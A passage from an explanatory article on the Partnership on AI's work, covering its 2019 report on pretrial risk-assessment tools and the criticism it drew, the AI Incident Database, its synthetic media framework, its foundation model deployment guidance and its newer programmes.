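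- Safety-critical AI had produced the AI Incident Database and was working on how to publish AI research responsibly.
- ABOUT ML dealt with documentation, meaning written records of how developers built a machine learning system and what data they used.
- AI, labour and the economy had produced a framework for workers' wellbeing, an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains, and research on the people who label data for AI systems.
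- AI and media integrity studied how people react to labels on manipulated media, and gathered views on tools that detect it.

Most of this was research or discussion among Partners, but PAI was already writing some recommendations for developers, especially in ABOUT ML.

### The 2019 report on risk assessment

Many US courts use risk-assessment tools to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. These statistical models, usually quite simple, predict whether someone will miss a court date or be arrested again. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which would have replaced cash bail with a system based on such tools. The law prompted PAI to study them. It published its findings on 26 April 2019 and announced them in *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019).

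About 30 to 40 Partners suggested or wrote parts of Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. PAI presented it as the widely held view of AI researchers, not the position of any member. It set ten minimum requirements, in three groups:

- Accuracy and bias: training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict, developers must measure and reduce bias, and a tool must not merge different predictions into one score.
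- Use by people: predictions must be easy to interpret and come with estimates of their uncertainty, and judges and other users must attend training.
- Governance: the tools must reflect public policy goals, outsiders must be able to inspect designs and training data, defendants must have the records they need to contest a score, and jurisdictions must keep auditing the tools they use.

The requirement about training data is probably the hardest to meet. No dataset records everyone who committed a crime, so developers use arrests. But police arrest black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, although both groups use the drug at similar rates. A model trained on arrests therefore partly reflects how police make arrests. PAI thought developers would need a second source of data to correct this, such as surveys of crime victims, and a way to check that the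 correction worked. It knew of no tool built this way.

Reducing bias is difficult because, when communities have different rates of reoffending, a tool generally can't equalise two measures: the share of people with each rating who reoffend, and the share of non-reoffenders who are rated high risk. Suppose that in each of two communities, 60% of the people a tool rates as high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it rates as low risk. In the first community, it rates 50 of 100 people as high risk. Sixty of the 100 don't reoffend, and 20 of those 60 (33%) were rated high risk. In the second, it rates 25 of 100 people as high risk. Seventy don't reoffend, and 10 of those 70 (14%) were rated high risk. PAI didn't choose which measure to equalise, but advised against tools that do extremely badly on either and suggested comparing the results of several methods.

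Judges can also misread a score. For one tool that PAI discussed, only 35% of the people at the top risk level missed court or were rearrested before trial, but a judge might naturally assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk of 80% to 100%.

PAI concluded that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. It said courts should not detain anyone based on a score alone, without a timely individual hearing, though it might be reasonable to use scores to release more people automatically. It said policymakers could either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until developers had solved the problems, or try to improve them. PAI's members could not agree on whether any tool could ever be good enough to justify detention without a hearing.

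PAI did not grade individual tools. Alice Xiang, who led the fairness work, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed directly to the research.

### Ochigame's criticism

In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame attacked PAI's part in this debate in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, published in The Intercept. Ochigame had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI Partner, in a group led by the lab's director, Joichi Ito.

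In November 2018, PAI's staff had asked academic Partners to contribute to a statement on S.B. 10 for the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts. Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and one of them thought PAI's draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ochigame argued that PAI's recommendations consistently suited technology companies, which preferred voluntary principles and technical fixes to bans. Another colleague wrote that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI" and that nonprofits' membership mostly gave it legitimacy. Ito complained privately to a hedge fund executive that PAI's people "water down stuff we try to say".

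Several of these complaints concern the draft, and the published report is much harder to read as an endorsement. PAI offered a halt to using the tools as one of its two options and noted that some of its experts doubted anyone could ever collect good enough data. It also urged legislatures to compare the tools with other possible reforms, not just with cash bail, which makes the tools harder to justify. But Ochigame is right that PAI still allowed for their use. It built the report around requirements for using them responsibly, which is a real concession for somebody who thinks the tools are unjust in principle.

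Ochigame's best point is that none of the major companies in PAI sold risk-assessment tools for pretrial decisions, so strict requirements did not hurt their business. Several did sell facial recognition, and PAI declined to take a stance on it. The report is good evidence that PAI would criticise an AI product harshly, but its main funders did not sell that product.

Ochigame also doubted PAI's claim that it did not lobby, and quoted its staff as seeing "room to impact this legislation". S.B. 10 had already passed by then, and the council was working on rules to apply it. US tax law generally doesn't count comments on such rules as lobbying, so PAI's claim was probably legally correct, but PAI was clearly trying to influence policy.

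Any effect of PAI's report on the law itself is hard to find. California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in November 2020, in a referendum that the bail industry had paid to get on the ballot, and nothing indicates that the report decided the result. Ochigame had urged the Media Lab to leave PAI, but the lab was still listed as a Partner in 2025.

### The AI Incident Database

PAI introduced the AI Incident Database, a public, searchable collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, in November 2020. In PAI's *When AI Systems Fail*, Sean McGregor, who represented the XPRIZE Foundation, a PAI Partner, explained that aviation became much safer partly because investigators recorded accidents and near misses, and that AI developers had no widely used equivalent.

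Each incident in the database has a number and can have several reports attached, mostly from the press and academic publications. In incident 72, for example, a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", and the user who had posted it was arrested. McGregor hoped that a company about to launch a translation feature would search the database, find this case, and clearly label its own translations as machine-generated.

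The database is now run by a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, rather than by PAI. The Collaborative was recruiting its founding staff in March 2022 (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022). McGregor is its executive director, and its voting board members are Patrick Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond, according to the AI Incident Database. The site credits Jingying Yang and Christine Custis, both from PAI, with significant early contributions.

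The database had since grown to more than 1,200 incidents by November 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, counted over 5,000 reports and more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and was looking for sponsors to cover rising costs. These numbers are good evidence that people consult the database, but not that companies have changed products because of it. The number of incidents also depends on what journalists cover and what editors find. The site lists one editor, Daniel Atherton, as the contributor of 902 incidents.

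### The synthetic media framework

PAI set up a policy department in 2022, Finlay's first full year as chief executive. It had already employed a policy director under Lyons, and it had sent comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on the institute's planned framework for managing AI risks. Under Finlay, PAI put more of its effort into detailed guidance for companies.

In February 2023, PAI published a framework for synthetic media (images, audio and video generated or altered, usually with AI). More than 50 organisations helped refine the text during 2022, including start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations and human rights groups. PAI had the main say over the wording and deliberately limited the role of policymakers, according to *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*.

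The framework has separate recommendations for three groups. Companies that build the technology should give users ways to disclose that content is synthetic, and should publish rules for its use. People who create synthetic media should explain how they got consent from those they depict, with exceptions for art and satire. Platforms and publishers should label synthetic content when they are confident they have detected it, and act promptly against harmful examples.

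Disclosure can be direct, such as a label that viewers see, or indirect, such as information in the file about its origin. Indirect disclosure especially helps platforms, because software can read it even when viewers don't notice it.

The framework is voluntary, as MIT Technology Review (2023) reported at its launch. PAI does not audit or certify anyone, and it compared the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws. Much of the wording is also soft, such as "take steps" and "make best efforts".

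None of PAI's founding companies was among the first ten supporters of its framework for AI-generated media. *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, published by PAI, lists them as Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and the human rights group WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a technology nonprofit that also signed up. Amazon, Apple and IBM are not among the organisations with published case studies, although each has had a director on PAI's board. So a company could fund PAI and help govern it without having to adopt its guidance.

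Supporters did have one firm duty, which was to write a case study every year on how they applied the framework. PAI published ten of these in March 2024, along with one of its own, and its site now lists eight more. That is only one for each of the 18 supporters, so there is little sign of yearly reporting.

The case studies vary a lot in how specific they are. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to keep them anonymous, and told viewers it had done so through both the narrator and captions. CBC considered a similar technique to protect a news source but decided against it, partly because audiences were not yet familiar with synthetic media. An outsider can judge specific decisions like these, while other organisations wrote about their policies in general terms, which PAI's open-ended template allowed.

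The signs of changed practice are stronger at OpenAI, which in 2024 began attaching a record of origin to images from its DALL·E model, using an industry standard called C2PA. The framework recommends this, but Adobe and others had been promoting the standard before PAI published anything, so it is unclear how much credit PAI deserves.

Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), who ran this work at PAI, acknowledged in *From Principles to Practices* that companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation. They could not force anyone to follow the guidelines, so they enforced the reporting duty instead, hoping it would help civil society hold companies to account. They also criticised OpenAI, a supporter, writing that its ban on generating images of public figures stifled satire as well and that the company should explain how it had weighed the risks.

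Some of the later cases cast doubt on the framework's methods. Stanford researchers, for example, found that visible labels do little to reduce the harm from AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, because that harm doesn't depend on whether viewers think an image is real.

### The guidance on foundation models

On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety, PAI released guidance for companies that develop foundation models. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on broad data, and other developers can build on them. PAI says it consulted experts affiliated with Anthropic, Google, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and others (Partnership on AI, 2023).

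Partnership on AI's directors also supported the project by consulting outside experts in July 2023 on how to promote transparency and accountability, according to PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023). There is no evidence that the directors changed the project's recommendations, but several of the companies helping to write the guidance had seats on PAI's board.

*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lets a company select a type of model and a way to release it, then lists practices for that combination. The three types are specialised models such as music generators, more general ones such as chatbots, and "frontier" models well beyond the current state of the art. The company can release the model openly, through a controlled service, as research, or only internally. The practices are divided into a suggested minimum and further recommendations.

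Even for a specialised model released openly, PAI's list of minimum practices is fairly long. The company should test for misuse and bias before release, pay its data labellers more than the local living wage, and publish a "key ingredient list". PAI wrote that the ingredient list "can include" computing power, model size and the approach to training data, so a company could leave out its approach to training data and still say it had followed the guidance.

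The categories quickly became outdated. In 2023, one possible sign of a frontier model was that it could execute commands or act directly in the real world, which many ordinary AI products now do. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) extended the guidance to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them, focusing particularly on open models.

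PAI described this guidance as being for "voluntary action". Unlike with the synthetic media framework, PAI doesn't appear to have asked companies to sign up or publish case studies. Several directors, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, praised the guidance at its launch, but their praise didn't commit anyone to following it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the guidance in its catalogue of AI tools, which makes it easier to find but doesn't show who uses it.

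Many large developers test models before release and publish documents about them, as PAI recommends. But OpenAI published such a document for GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the guidance came out, so these practices are weak evidence that PAI influenced companies. PAI may have written down what some were already doing, which could still be useful if it raised standards among the others.

Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who later joined the board, welcomed the guidance but called for updated regulation of the harms that automated systems already cause. PAI has also tried to help governments write compatible rules. Its *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares what eight policy frameworks require developers to document about foundation models, and warns against inconsistent requirements.

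### New subjects in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 PAI published three reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy instead of only answering questions. According to PAI, the reports covered what agents can do, how countries might govern them together, and what questions policymakers should ask.

PAI also began to work more with companies that use AI rather than develop it. It launched an initiative for them in April 2025, and its Enterprise AI Steering Committee now advises on responsible use in large organisations. In February 2026 it announced a forum on the subject with the bank JPMorganChase, ahead of the AI summit in India. These companies could give PAI a broader base than AI developers alone, though they have their own interest in rules that are cheap to follow. In December 2025 PAI also named the first members of a European Steering Committee, its first such committee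 outside the United States (Partnership on AI lists these announcements).

A broader programme on AI and human connection grew out of the synthetic media work. It covers how AI affects relationships and trust between people. In 2026 PAI also started an initiative on economic futures, which continues its long-running interest in work and wages.

Changes to the menu on PAI's website give a rough idea of what it dropped. In July 2025 the menu still had an entry for fairness, transparency and accountability together with ABOUT ML. By September PAI had removed that entry and renamed "Safety-Critical AI" as "AI Safety". By May 2026 it had also removed AI and media integrity, and the menu included the human connection programme.

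In May 2026, the Partnership on AI's website menu included inclusive research and design, a programme that helps developers involve the people their systems affect. In July, the menu listed PAI's programmes under "Research" instead of "Our Work", and this one was missing. PAI had published guidance from the programme as recently as April 2025. It doesn't seem to have announced closing the programme or merging it into another, and the menu change alone doesn't show which happened.

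### How much the focus changed

PAI moved from studies and discussion towards guidance for companies and advice to governments. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 2024 as a year of putting earlier guidance into practice. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surely sped up the shift, but doesn't fully explain it, because PAI began drafting the synthetic media framework ten months earlier, soon after Finlay's strategic review.

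Much of the earlier work carried over into the new documents. PAI's studies of media labels informed the synthetic media framework. The minimum on pay in the model guidance reflects its research on data workers, and the "key ingredient list" continues the aim of ABOUT ML. The clearest loss is work like the 2019 criminal justice report, which covered how public authorities use AI on people who can't refuse it.

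The newer work is a harder test of PAI's independence than the bail report, because foundation models and synthetic media are central to the businesses of several founding companies. PAI's advice on these subjects is useful and fairly detailed, but PAI cannot enforce it and keeps no public record of who fails to follow it.

The companies also have other places to agree on safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, three months before PAI released its model guidance, and in September 2026 leading AI companies were discussing a standards body. The Forum's members are all companies, whereas charities and universities help write PAI's guidance and hold seats on its board. But developers may find it easier to share technical details with each other when critics aren't present. Google and Microsoft belong to both PAI and the Forum, so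 they can choose where to raise a difficult question.
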